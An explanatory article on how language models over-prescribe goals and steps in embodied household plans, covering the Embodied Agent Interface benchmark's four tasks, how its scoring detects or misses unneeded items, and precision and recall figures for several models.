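# Over-prescription in plans written by language models: why unrequested goals appear and whether prompts can forbid them

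## What is over-prescription in a plan written by a language model?

Over-prescription means listing goals, states, relationships or actions that a task does not require. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this when they turn an everyday instruction into a plan for an agent that acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a household robot. This is called embodied planning.

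In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a formal list of the conditions that should hold at the end of a simulated household task called "Drink". Its list included open(freezer) and inside(water, glass). Read literally, the first condition means that the task is complete only if the freezer is open at the end.

Li and colleagues class both entries as intermediate states, meaning conditions that hold on the way to the goal but are not part of it. The agent may well have to open the freezer to get something out, but opening it is a plan step, an action that the agent carries out. The final goal is whatever must be true when the agent stops, and a person who asks for a drink will usually want the freezer shut by then. The water in the glass is less clearly a mistake, and people can reasonably dispute the annotators' decision to leave it out of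 the goal.

### How a planner describes a kitchen

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one situation to another. Its description of the kitchen contains objects (a freezer, a glass, the agent) and true-or-false features, which are either conditions of single objects or relations between objects. Li and colleagues write a whole situation as *s* = ⟨*U*, *F*⟩, where *U* is a fixed, finite set of objects and *F* is the set of features that describe them. The field uses "state" for both the whole situation and one condition of one object, such as open(freezer).

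An action is a name plus the objects it applies to, as in OPEN(freezer). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Together, the preconditions and effects form a transition model, which takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation.

A formal goal is a test that a program can run on what the agent did and on the situation it left behind. The benchmark has three types of goal:

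- A **state goal** is a required condition of one object, such as clean(cup).
- A **relation goal** is a required relation between two objects, such as on(cup, table).
- An **action goal** is an action that the agent must itself perform. Petting a cat leaves no trace that a simulator could check afterwards, so the goal for "pet the cat" has to name the action touch(cat).

To put things in order, the benchmark borrows from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Two connectives are enough to read most of it. The sign ∧ means "and". The word **then** means that one thing comes before another: "φ₁ **then** φ₂" is true of a run of events if someone could cut the run at some point so that φ₁ comes true before the cut and φ₂ after it. The goals that models write for the benchmark all have this form:

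*a*₁ **then** … **then** *a*ₖ **then** (*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₗ)

This means taking these actions in this order, then reaching a situation where all of these conditions hold at once. Either the list of actions or the list of conditions can be empty.

Because of this format, GPT-4o's answer to "Drink" has a more serious problem than wordiness. Actions can appear before the last **then**, but conditions can appear only in the bracket at the end. The format can't express "open at some point", so a model that writes open(freezer) is requiring the freezer to still be open when the plan finishes.

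*Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) prints the complete reference goal, the annotated answer against which the benchmark scores a model, for the instruction "wash dishes with dishwasher". The two state goals are that the dishwasher is closed and that it is on. The three relation goals place the plate, the cup and the dish soap in the dishwasher (the benchmark writes this relation as ON). There are no action goals. Lei and Liang point out that walking to the kitchen and opening the dishwasher are intermediate steps. If the door starts out closed, a robot must open it to load the machine. But a model that added open(dishwasher) to these goals would make them impossible to satisfy together, because the door would have to be open and closed at once.

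### Two simulators and four tasks

The Embodied Agent Interface benchmark takes its tasks from two older simulators. One of them, VirtualHome, covers everyday activities such as drinking, watching television or washing dishes, at a fairly coarse level of detail. The benchmark uses 338 VirtualHome instructions across 26 kinds of task, and the annotated plans average 8.76 actions. The goals consist of 340 state goals, 299 relation goals and 162 action goals.

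BEHAVIOR contributes 100 tasks with longer plans, averaging 14.6 actions. It has 520 relation goals, 153 state goals and no action goals. Many of these goals refer to objects in general. For example, one requires apples to be paired with jars and placed inside them, but doesn't specify which apple goes in which jar. Li and colleagues treat any pairing that satisfies the general goal as valid, so a model that picks an unexpected jar has not over-prescribed.

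The benchmark splits planning into four tasks and tests each one separately, using existing data or ordinary software for the other three. A model that adds an open freezer as a goal in the first task therefore does not lower its score in the others.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must return | Example of an unneeded addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Starting situation, everyday instruction | Formal goal | open(freezer) as a final goal of "Drink" |
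| Subgoal decomposition | Starting situation, formal goal | States to pass through, in order | A state that already holds at the start |
| Action sequencing | Starting situation, formal goal, transition model | List of actions | Opening a box twice |
| Transition modeling | Starting situation, formal goal, names of actions | Preconditions and effects of each action | A precondition that the action does not have |

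The project page of the Embodied Agent Interface uses one chore as an example for all four. The instruction tells the robot to clean some trays, a bowl and the refrigerator with a rag, and to leave the rag next to the sink. In goal interpretation, the model must match these words to particular objects, such as refrigerator number 97 and sink number 82, and specify what should be true of them at the end.

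In subgoal decomposition, the answer for part of the chore is a sequence of six states: the rag is next to the sink, the sink is on, the rag is soaked, the sink is off, the refrigerator is open, and the refrigerator has no stains. In action sequencing, the same part takes seven actions, because getting the rag to the sink requires both grasping it and placing it. In transition modeling, the answer gives the preconditions and effects of an action such as "soak". The agent must be holding the object and be next to the sink, and the sink must be on. The only effect is that the object is soaked.

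Which additions are unneeded depends on the task. Subgoal decomposition asks for intermediate states, so open(fridge.97) is a valid entry. The typical unneeded addition there is a state that already holds. Li and colleagues found that in VirtualHome the starting situation often satisfies some of the goals, and that models planned for them anyway. In action sequencing, plans can likewise include unneeded actions, such as switching on a light that is already on.

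In transition modeling, the model writes rules for actions instead of a plan, so over-prescription takes the form of an unnecessary precondition or effect. If a model wrote that the refrigerator must be open before anyone can soak a rag, a planner following that rule would open the refrigerator for no reason. A superfluous effect can instead lead the planner to skip work that still needs doing. Li and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to overstate spatial relations in preconditions and object states in effects. The models also understated object states in preconditions and spatial relations in effects, so the same rules contained both over-prescription and omissions.

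Researchers have kept using these four tasks since Li and colleagues first tested models on them. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which 58 teams worked on them. The 2026 edition of the Embodied Agent Interface Challenge, at the computer-vision conference CVPR, has the same four tasks.

### A necessary step can be a wrong goal

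Preparatory actions can still be necessary. Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Structured Self-Consistency*, stress that a plan must spell out preconditions that people take for granted, such as opening a container before taking something out of it. Bao and colleagues give the example of an instruction to put milk in the fridge, which leaves out walking to the fridge, opening the door and having a free hand. A simulator needs all of these made explicit.

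Whether an item is over-prescribed depends on the list it appears in. OPEN(fridge) belongs in the action sequence for the milk, and open(fridge) belongs among the subgoals. The same condition in the list of final goals is an error, unless the instruction asks for an open fridge. A model that has learned to generate every preparatory step is well equipped for action sequencing, but it can fail at goal interpretation by listing those steps as final goals.

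### Errors that look similar

Over-prescription differs from hallucination, though the two are easy to confuse. Hallucination has a narrower meaning in embodied planning than in everyday talk about chatbots. *HEAL* (2025), a study of hallucination in embodied agents, uses the term for output that does not fit the scene because it includes an object that is not there or a state outside the permitted set. The goal open(freezer) in "Drink" is not a hallucination, since the freezer is in the scene and can be open. It is over-prescription because the task does not call for it.

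In one clear hallucination from the benchmark, GPT-4o used an action called POUR when planning subgoals for "make coffee", though POUR was not on the list of allowed actions. Demirhan and Zadrozny, who entered the 2025 competition, report in *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning* (2026) that they often met the same problem. Their models produced well-formed answers that referred to missing objects, frequently under plausible but incorrect names, or that chose actions outside the fixed vocabulary. A program can catch these errors by looking up each name in the inventory. That check would miss an open freezer, because every name in the entry is valid.

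Omission is the opposite fault, where a plan leaves out a step or goal it needs. For example, a plan may have the agent release a book without first picking it up, or take an object out of a closed box without opening it. For a task about cleaning sneakers, every model that Li and colleagues tested omitted a required goal, the relation between the shoe and the floor.

The benchmark also uses the label "affordance error" for actions that an object does not permit, such as opening a shelf, which has no door. By contrast, the agent may carry out an over-prescribed action without trouble.

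Some answers mix these faults. For "serve a meal", the reference goal puts the chicken on a plate and the plate on the table. Models wrote that the chicken was on the table. That answer omits a required relation and adds one the task does not ask for, but it is better seen as a garbled version of the right goal than as an extra goal.

### The benchmark's own words

"Over-prescription" is not a standard term in this literature. Bao and colleagues do not use it in the organisers' report, nor do Demirhan and Zadrozny in their account of their own entry. Li and colleagues refer to intermediate goals, false-positive goals and additional steps, which each overlap with over-prescription but do not match it exactly.

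"Intermediate goal" is the closest term for over-prescription. It describes the mistake in "Drink", where a state from the middle of the plan appears in the list of final goals. It does not cover an added requirement that is not on any path to the goal, such as requiring an unrelated lamp to be on.

A false-positive goal is a predicted goal that is absent from the reference goals. Such goals lower a model's precision, the share of its predicted goals that are correct. The open freezer and the unrelated lamp are both false positives, but so are the chicken on the table and relations written backwards, such as a dishwasher on a plate. The number of false positives is therefore an upper limit on over-prescription in goal interpretation, provided the reference goals can be trusted.

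Li and colleagues call an action an "additional step" only when its effect already holds at the moment the agent attempts it, as with the light that is already on. Suppose a plan for having a drink has the agent open a closed cupboard that plays no part in the task. Opening the cupboard changes something, so it isn't an additional step, but it is still over-prescription by the definition used here.

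## How do benchmarks detect a goal or step that was not needed?

The Embodied Agent Interface benchmark tests its four tasks in different ways, and some of the tests catch far more over-prescription than others. In goal interpretation, a program compares the model's goals with a reference list, so every extra goal lowers the score. In action sequencing and subgoal decomposition, the program runs the plan in a simulator and checks that it works, so a plan with many pointless steps can still pass. The transition modeling test compares the model's output with a reference and also checks whether planning succeeds.

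### Scoring a list of goals

For goal interpretation, the model has to return its goals in JSON, a standard text format that programs can read. *Goal Interpretation*, a page in the documentation for Embodied Agent Interface's released code, describes the scoring. The program parses the answer, handles format errors and nonexistent objects or states, and compares the remaining goals with the reference goals. Li and colleagues record malformed and hallucinated entries separately, so these do not count as extra goals.

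The comparison yields three counts: correct predictions, or true positives (TP); false positives (FP); and reference goals that the model left out, or false negatives (FN). The scores follow from these:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The instruction "wash dishes with dishwasher" from the previous section has two state goals and three relation goals. Suppose a model returns eight goals. Four are correct: the two state goals, that the dishwasher is closed and running, and the relation goals for the plate and the cup. Three are extra: open(dishwasher), plugged_in(dishwasher) and next_to(agent, dishwasher). The eighth puts a sponge in the dishwasher, but the scene contains no sponge, so the filter removes it. The relation goal for the dish soap is missing.

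| Goal type | Reference | Predicted | Correct | Extra | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Relation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| All | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 57.1% | 80% | 66.7% |

F1 is the same in every row, although the state goals contain only additions and the relation goals contain one addition and one omission. Detecting over-prescription therefore requires separate precision and recall scores.

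The scores also don't reflect how much damage an extra goal does. The goals open(dishwasher) and plugged_in(dishwasher) each count as one false positive, but the first makes the whole list impossible to satisfy, while the second is probably harmless because the machine needs power to run.

Dividing recall by precision gives a simple index of over-prescription:

recall / precision = [TP / (TP + FN)] ÷ [TP / (TP + FP)] = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

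The number of correct goals cancels out, provided there is at least one, leaving the number of predicted goals per reference goal. In the example, this is 7/5, or 1.4. The index is useful because Li and colleagues publish each model's precision and recall but not the underlying counts. It works on their overall scores because they pool the counts instead of averaging percentages. In VirtualHome, for instance, dividing GPT-4o's recall of 59.1% by its precision of 26.4% gives about 2.2 predicted goals per reference goal.

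An index of 1 does not rule out over-prescription. The relation goals in the example have an index of 1, but one of the three predictions is still extra, and the omission of the dish soap hides it. Subtracting recall from the index solves this, because it leaves the number of false positives per reference goal:

FP / (TP + FN) = recall / precision − recall

For the relation goals this comes to 1 − 0.667 = 0.333, or one false positive for three reference goals.

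Both figures cover only well-formed predictions. Nobody asked for the sponge either, but the filter removed it before the count. A model that invents many objects can therefore seem to over-prescribe less than it does.

Precision also depends on how many goals the reference lists per instruction. VirtualHome has 162 action goals for 338 instructions. If a model named one action goal for every instruction, at most 162 of its 338 predictions could be correct, so its precision could not exceed 48%.

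All of this relies on the annotators' view of what a task requires. The VirtualHome instructions come from RobotHow, a collection of household tasks that records the situation at the end of each script but gives no precise formal goal. That situation can include incidental details, such as the agent being on a chair after "turn on light". To define the goals, Li and colleagues looked for final states shared by all instructions for the same kind of task, ran alternative action sequences to see where the final states overlapped, and then edited the goals by hand.

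This is a sensible way to separate requirements from side effects, since a condition that holds however someone does the task is more likely to be part of the goal. Cases such as the water in the glass still require judgement. Li and colleagues report that human raters gave the annotated actions a mean of 3.73 out of 5 for accuracy, but they report no separate rating of the goal lists.

### Checking actions one at a time

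In action sequencing, the program first looks for plans that it cannot parse, names outside the vocabulary, and actions with the wrong number of objects. It then runs the plan and puts each action through a series of checks:

1. Does the object permit this action? If not, the program reports an affordance error.
2. Does the effect of the action already hold? If so, the program reports an additional step.
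3. Do the preconditions hold? If so, there is no error.
4. If the preconditions do not hold, did they hold at any earlier point in the plan? If they never did, the program reports a missing step. If they did, it reports a wrong order.

If a robot tries to release a book it never picked up, a step is missing. If it had already picked the book up and put it on the table, the release came too late.

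The order of the checks determines which error the program reports. Suppose a plan opens a box twice. The second OPEN fails both the effect check and the precondition check, because the box is already open and OPEN requires a closed box. The program checks effects first, so it reports an additional step. If it checked preconditions first, it would report a wrong order, since the box was closed earlier in the plan. If the box had been open from the start, checking preconditions first would instead produce a missing-step error, which implies that the robot should have closed the box before opening it.

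A plan can contain an additional step and still count as executable, although Li and colleagues list additional steps among the reasons why a plan fails to run. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote subgoals for VirtualHome, 92.0% of its plans were executable and 24.6% had an additional-step error. These figures add up to 116.6%, so at least 16.6% of the plans were executable despite having this error. In an appendix, Li and colleagues use a better term, "additional step warnings".

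The additional-step rate also appears to count plans rather than actions. Embodied Agent Interface's *Action Sequencing* reports sample results for OpenAI's o1-preview in which a rate of 0.03 means that 3% of the action sequences had additional steps. If so, a plan that switches on a light twice adds as much to the rate as one that switches it on ten times.

The same documentation page defines additional steps as "unnecessary actions that were included". The actual check is much narrower, as one of the page's examples can show. The task is to fill four gift baskets, each with a candle, a cookie, some cheese and a bow. o1-preview solved it in 32 actions (16 grasps and 16 placements).

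Now add two actions at the start, LEFT_GRASP(candle_3) and LEFT_RELEASE(candle_3), so that the robot picks up a candle and drops it on the floor. The two actions pass every check:

- **Affordance:** The candle is small enough to hold, as the original plan shows.
- **Effect:** The candle is not in the robot's hand before the grasp, and it is not on the floor before the release. Neither action is an additional step.
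- **Preconditions:** The robot's hand is empty before the grasp and holds the candle before the release.

The original 32 actions still work afterwards because the robot can pick up the candle from the floor just as well as from the table. The longer plan fills all four baskets, so it counts as a success with no errors, and it still would if the robot picked up and dropped the candle a hundred times before starting.

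Checking the goal at the end does not catch unneeded steps either, because the check covers only the conditions in the goal. A plan could leave an irrelevant cupboard open and still succeed. If the goal names actions, the plan must include them in the right order, but it may include other actions between them. The documentation lists no metric for plan length and no comparison with the shortest plan.

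A test could find these detours by deleting actions and running the shorter plan. It would have to delete the grasp and the release together, because deleting only the grasp would leave the robot with nothing to release.

A less obvious gap is that the definition of an additional step doesn't clearly cover actions that have no effect in the simulator. VirtualHome has about ten of these, including reading. If a robot reads the same book twice for no reason, the second reading has no effect that could already be in place, so it is unclear whether it counts as an additional step.

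### Turning subgoals into actions

Subgoal decomposition has no reference answer, because there are usually several ways to reach a goal. Embodied Agent Interface's *Subgoal Decomposition* gives the example of washing clothes, which a robot can do by hand or with a machine. The benchmark therefore converts the model's subgoals into actions and applies the checks described above.

Li and colleagues describe the conversion as a breadth-first search. From the starting situation, the program tries every action, then every sequence of two actions, and so on, until the first subgoal holds. It then searches from that situation for a way to reach the second subgoal, and continues through the rest of the list. If a path to the next subgoal exists, the search finds a shortest one, so it adds no detours of its own between subgoals.

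Taken literally, this method would miss subgoals that already hold. If the washing machine is plugged in at the start, the search for plugged_in(washing_machine) would return no actions, so the checker would have nothing to flag. Yet Li and colleagues give this case as an example of an additional-step error.

The Embodied Agent Interface documentation suggests an explanation. The released code first translates each subgoal into short, ready-made lists of actions. In VirtualHome, for example, the robot can clean an object by finding and wiping it or by finding and washing it. The code then tries combinations of these lists in the simulator. A subgoal can therefore produce an action even when its target state already holds, and the checker can report that action as an additional step.

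The program drops other unneeded subgoals when it translates a plan into actions. In the documentation's example from BEHAVIOR, o1-preview had to plan how to move three pieces of plywood from the living room to the kitchen. It wrote 11 subgoals, five of which gave only the robot's location. The program turned the list into six actions, a grasp and a placement for each piece, because BEHAVIOR moves the robot to the right place automatically. The five location subgoals may reasonably describe the journey, but the simulator did not need them, and the answer counted as a success with no errors.

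The scoring is also generous when a list of subgoals has several translations. A list counts as executable if at least one translation runs, and as successful if at least one reaches the goal. If every translation fails, the program uses the one with the fewest errors for its statistics, so it can miss additional steps that occur only in the others.

The benchmark's prompt for this task prohibits redundant states, defined as those that are "either not necessary or has been satisfied before". The checker can catch only states that already hold, so an unnecessary state that does not yet hold passes in the same way as the dropped candle.

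### Matching the rules for actions

In transition modeling, the model writes the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The benchmark breaks them into clauses, each stating a condition, and compares these with clauses written by experts. It pairs each of the model's clauses with at most one expert clause, choosing the pairs so that as many as possible match.

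The benchmark paper gives two different rules for scoring unmatched clauses. In the appendix text, unmatched predicted clauses count as false positives and unmatched reference clauses as false negatives, and precision, recall and F1 are calculated as they are for goals. The pseudocode in the same appendix instead divides the number of matches by the length of the shorter list.

The action "soak" from the refrigerator chore, with its three preconditions, shows the difference.

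| Predicted preconditions | Precision (text) | Recall (text) | F1 (text) | Score (pseudocode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three and two unneeded ones | 60% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| One of the three | 100% | 33.3% | 50% | 100% |
| One of the three and one unneeded one | 50% | 33.3% | 40% | 50% |

Scoring with the pseudocode would be useless for measuring over-prescription, because a model that lists all the correct clauses can add any number of others without losing a point. A model can also leave out most of the clauses and get full marks, as long as those it writes are correct.

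The published results fit the text better than the pseudocode. Li and colleagues report different values for precision and recall, such as 80.2% and 41.5% for GPT-4o's object states in VirtualHome. The pseudocode gives only one number for each pair of lists, regardless of their order, so it could not produce these results by itself. Embodied Agent Interface's *Transition Modeling* also lists precision, recall and F1 among the outputs of the released code, with separate results for preconditions and effects.

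The pseudocode may apply only inside compound clauses, such as a group of conditions joined by "or". In that case, an extra clause in the main list would lower precision, but an extra condition inside a group might not. The paper's text rules out this exception, because it counts a compound clause as unmatched if any part of it fails to match. The documentation page omits the matching function, so it is unclear from that page which version the code follows. In the main list, though, low precision is a reasonable sign of over-prescription or wrong clauses.

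The benchmark also runs a planner on the predicted rules and counts a success if the planner finds a plan. This test penalizes additions much less. The planner can meet an unneeded precondition by adding a step, such as opening the refrigerator before soaking a rag. The precondition causes a failure only if the planner has no way to satisfy it. Li and colleagues describe one such case, in which a model required an object to be "wearable", a property missing from the vocabulary.

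Unneeded effects can make success easier because they let the planner skip necessary work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a plan based on the predicted rules may fail in the actual environment.

A stricter test puts one predicted rule into an otherwise correct set and runs the planner again. If the planner then finds no plan, that rule is incompatible with the rest. This test exposed an error in GPT-4o's rule for plugging in a device, which went undetected when all the rules came from the model. An unneeded precondition would still pass if the correct rules can satisfy it.

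### How much the average score reflects additions

Li and colleagues average the results into one score per model. Goal F1 and the success rates for subgoals and action sequences each count for a quarter. The last quarter is the mean of F1 and the planner success rate in transition modeling.

Unneeded items that do no practical harm lower only the two F1 scores, which make up 37.5% of the average. The other 62.5% comes from success rates, which do not change when a model adds unneeded steps that the robot or planner can carry out. A model that pads its plans could therefore still have a high average.

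Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026* announces an updated evaluation suite with "enhanced metrics" and limits the competition to VirtualHome, so its scores may not be directly comparable with the 2024 results.

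## How often do models add goals and steps, and of which kinds?

In 2024, language models typically listed two to three times as many goals as VirtualHome tasks required. On BEHAVIOR tasks, the stronger models listed about the right number. Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested 18 models on the 338 VirtualHome instructions and the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Cohere. Newer models have since replaced them all, and later publications cover some of these in much less detail.

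### Extra goals in 2024

The table gives precision and recall for five of the models, and the number of goals each model listed per reference goal (recall divided by precision).

| Model | VirtualHome precision | VirtualHome recall | Goals listed per reference goal | BEHAVIOR precision | BEHAVIOR recall | Goals listed per reference goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.7% | 69.6% | 3.2 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 1.0 |
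| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 59.1% | 2.2 | 76.5% | 82.2% | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 31.8% | 65.4% | 2.1 | 78.1% | 85.4% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.6% | 39.3% | 1.2 | 78.8% | 80.4% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.5% | 58.0% | 3.3 | 64.7% | 78.3% | 1.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the 801 VirtualHome reference goals than any other model, but almost four in five of the goals it listed were wrong. Its scores imply that it listed about 2,570 goals, of which roughly 2,010 were false positives.

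Some of those false positives may be garbled versions of goals that Claude missed, like the chicken placed directly on the table. But Claude missed only about 240 reference goals, so even if each has a garbled counterpart among the false positives, nearly 1,770 extra goals remain. Claude therefore added between 2.2 and 2.5 unneeded goals per reference goal, assuming the reference goals correctly reflect what the tasks require. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 1.6 for GPT-4o, 1.1 to 1.4 for o1-preview and 0.2 to 0.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

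Claude listed about as many goals per task on BEHAVIOR (7.0) as per instruction on VirtualHome (7.6), but the reference lists average 6.7 goals per BEHAVIOR task and only 2.4 per VirtualHome instruction. GPT-4o and o1-preview wrote shorter lists for VirtualHome, with about five goals per instruction, but these were still twice as long as the reference lists.

Some weaker models also over-prescribed on BEHAVIOR. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral, had 44.4% precision and 71.3% recall, which means it wrote 1.6 goals for each reference goal.

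Across 18 models, F1 for goal interpretation ranged from 22.4% to 42.7% on VirtualHome and from 28.3% to 82.7% on BEHAVIOR. Only Cohere's Command R scored higher on VirtualHome than on BEHAVIOR, by less than a point. An appendix summary by Li and colleagues lists Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 on VirtualHome as 82.0%, but the full results give 36.2%, which is consistent with its precision and recall.

### Actions, states and relations

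Action goals account for the largest surplus. Multiplying each goal type's ratio by its number of reference goals gives an estimate of how many goals each model listed on VirtualHome. The totals agree with the models' overall scores to within ten goals.

| | State goals | Relation goals | Action goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 340 | 299 | 162 | 801 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 820 | 610 | 1,140 | 2,570 |
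| GPT-4o | 700 | 410 | 680 | 1,790 |
| o1-preview | 730 | 420 | 510 | 1,650 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 340 | 50 | 550 | 940 |

(The models' figures are rounded to the nearest ten, so rows may not add up exactly.)

Claude found 160 of the 162 action goals in the reference, a recall of 98.8%. Its precision was 14.0%, so it listed about 1,140 action goals in total (160 / 0.14), of which about one in seven was correct. It listed an average of 3.4 action goals per instruction, while the reference has fewer than 0.5.

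About 980 of Claude's action goals were therefore extra, and they make up half of all its false positives on VirtualHome. They can't be garbled versions of missed action goals, because Claude missed only two. Some may repeat a state goal in another form. For instance, if the television is off at the start and must be on at the end, requiring the robot to switch it on adds little. The scores don't show how many of the extra actions are harmless in this way.

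A model can also list many extra actions and miss many of the right ones. OpenAI's o1-mini listed about 680 action goals, four times as many as the reference, but found only 56.8% of the goals in the reference.

Claude, GPT-4o and o1-preview also added some state goals and omitted others. Each listed more than twice as many as the reference, but found only about 60% of the right ones.

Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to add few goals overall, mainly because it left out nearly all the relation goals on VirtualHome, where it found about 22 of 299 (7.2% recall). It listed about 890 state and action goals there, 1.8 times the 502 in the reference. On BEHAVIOR it found 76.7% of the relation goals, so it can write them.

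GPT-4o and o1-preview also added state goals on BEHAVIOR. Each listed about 1.4 state goals for every one in the reference, with 95% recall and 67% precision. These additions barely affect the models' overall ratios because BEHAVIOR has more than three times as many relation goals as state goals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's state goals were much more accurate, with 94.0% precision and 92.8% recall.

### Steps whose effect already holds

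Li and colleagues report how often the checker found an additional step in a plan, meaning an action whose effect already held. The table summarizes the rates for all 18 models.

| Task | Simulator | Lowest rate | Mean rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal decomposition | VirtualHome | 10.4% | 17.7% | 33.7% |
| Subgoal decomposition | BEHAVIOR | 0% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Action sequencing | VirtualHome | 1.3% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
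| Action sequencing | BEHAVIOR | 0% | 3.5% | 15.0% |

These errors are common only in VirtualHome subgoals. BEHAVIOR tasks rarely begin with their goals already satisfied, so models have fewer chances to plan for something that is already true. BEHAVIOR has 100 tasks, so each percentage point represents one plan, and differences of a few points between models mean little.

How often a model adds steps when writing subgoals does not reliably predict how often it adds them when writing action sequences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had additional steps in 24.6% of its VirtualHome subgoal plans but in only 1.3% of its action sequences. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest rate of any model for VirtualHome subgoals and the highest for action sequences. The two rates are also not directly comparable, because the benchmark's program turns subgoals into actions and can create an additional step in the process.

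Li and colleagues describe additional steps as the most frequent error even for the strongest models, but their figures support this only for VirtualHome subgoals, where it holds for every model except Llama 3 8B. Elsewhere, missing steps are much more common than additional ones. GPT-4o's action sequences for VirtualHome had missing steps in 15.1% of cases and additional steps in 2.3%. Its subgoals for BEHAVIOR had missing steps in 36.0% of cases and additional steps in 5.0%.

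The rates of other errors suggest that additional steps do not stop a plan from running. The checker seems to record the unneeded action and continue. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's VirtualHome subgoals, the executable plans and the plans with other errors add up to about 100%, so no plans appear to have failed because of an additional step. The sums for GPT-4o and o1-preview are also about 100% on both simulators.

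Models that add more steps don't necessarily reach fewer goals. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest rate of additional steps for VirtualHome subgoals, 33.7%, and completed 83.1% of the tasks, while Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest rate and completed 70.4%.

Letting a model revise a failed plan can add a few such steps. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o feedback on its errors and let it plan again, its task success in BEHAVIOR action sequencing rose from 47% to 59%, while its additional-step rate rose only from 0% to 3%.

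### Extra conditions in the rules for actions

In transition modeling, models tended to overstate spatial relations in preconditions and object states in effects. Li and colleagues give an example of an overstated effect. In a rule for cleaning a stained object with a brush, the model wrote that the brush would no longer be stained, when the action should clean the object.

The detailed scores combine preconditions and effects, so additions on one side can offset omissions on the other. For object states in VirtualHome, omissions outnumber additions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 86.1% precision and 46.7% recall, so it wrote about half as many conditions as the experts and got most of them right. For spatial relations, GPT-4o wrote about as many conditions as the experts, but about 60% of them were wrong.

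Over-prescription is clearest in conditions about which way the agent faces. The experts' rules include such conditions for some actions, such as watching television. Claude 3 Opus included 96.9% of the experts' conditions of this kind, but only 46.3% of the ones it wrote matched the experts'. It therefore wrote about twice as many as they did.

The reference seems to have only 32 conditions in this category, since most of the models' recall figures are multiples of 1/32. If so, Claude 3 Opus found 31 of them but wrote 67 conditions in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet also found 31 and wrote only 33. A model could therefore find nearly all the necessary conditions without adding many unnecessary ones.

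### Results since 2024

As a baseline in the 2025 competition, Bao and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro zero-shot, without training on the task or added techniques. Its F1 for goal interpretation was 37.8% on VirtualHome and 85.4% on BEHAVIOR. The best scores in 2024 were 42.7% and 82.7%, so there is no sign of a large improvement on VirtualHome without extra help.

The comparison is rough because the competition used a different test set. According to Bao and colleagues, the hidden set had 4,745 instructions and included six newly annotated scenarios. Scores on another task also suggest that the VirtualHome test changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 71.3% of the subgoal tasks, compared with 87.0% for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. The drop is more plausibly due to a harder test than to a weaker model.

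The published description of the hidden set is hard to reconcile with its stated size of 4,745 plans. It lists 1,360 state goals, 1,196 relation goals and 648 action goals. These counts and the number of action steps are all exactly four times the 2024 VirtualHome figures. At the stated average of 8.76 steps per plan, that many steps would cover only about 1,350 plans. The goal counts may therefore describe the old data, perhaps counted once for each of the four tasks, so they can't reliably be used to estimate how many goals Gemini 2.5 Pro added.

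A larger obstacle is that the competition report gives only F1 for goal interpretation. An F1 of 37.8% could come from a model that lists as many goals as the reference answer and gets 38% of them right, or from one that lists three times as many and includes 76% of the reference goals.

A high F1 is more informative because it limits how many extra goals a model could have listed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4% on BEHAVIOR, so it listed at most 1.34 goals per reference goal, even if it found every reference goal. Its VirtualHome score allows for up to 4.3 goals per reference goal.

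Demirhan and Zadrozny kept the official prompts for their competition entry and did not train a model. They asked the model for a new answer only when its output had an invalid structure. Their goal interpretation scores were 22.1% on VirtualHome and 78.7% on BEHAVIOR. They too publish a single score per simulator. The VirtualHome score is about the same as that of the weakest model from 2024.

They attribute the differences between simulators to the environments, reasoning that the rest of their system was the same for both. But they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for BEHAVIOR and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for VirtualHome, so the model may explain part of the gap. The environment very likely matters too, since 17 of the 18 models in 2024 scored higher on BEHAVIOR.

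Xu and colleagues report precision and recall for two small open-weight models on the 338 VirtualHome instructions. They wrote their own prompts, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures. Before they added their own technique, Qwen2.5-7B had 72.3% recall and 9.0% precision on action goals, which means it listed about eight for each one in the reference. OpenPangu-7B had 46.7% recall and 9.7% precision, so it listed nearly five. As in 2024, the models added fewer state goals. Qwen listed about 2.1 for each one in the reference, and OpenPangu listed about 1.5.

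Their overall figures do not fit this breakdown. They report an overall precision of 49.2% for Qwen, but its precision is at most 26.7% for any type of goal, and the pooled precision cannot exceed the highest of the three. The large surplus of action goals matches the earlier results, but the exact ratios may be unreliable.

*ReCAPA* (2026) also covers newer models, comparing Claude 4 and o1-preview with its own system for correcting errors before they spread through a plan. The system's goal F1 on BEHAVIOR is 84.8%, higher than either model's. Because the comparison again uses F1, it does not show whether Claude 4 adds fewer goals than its predecessors.

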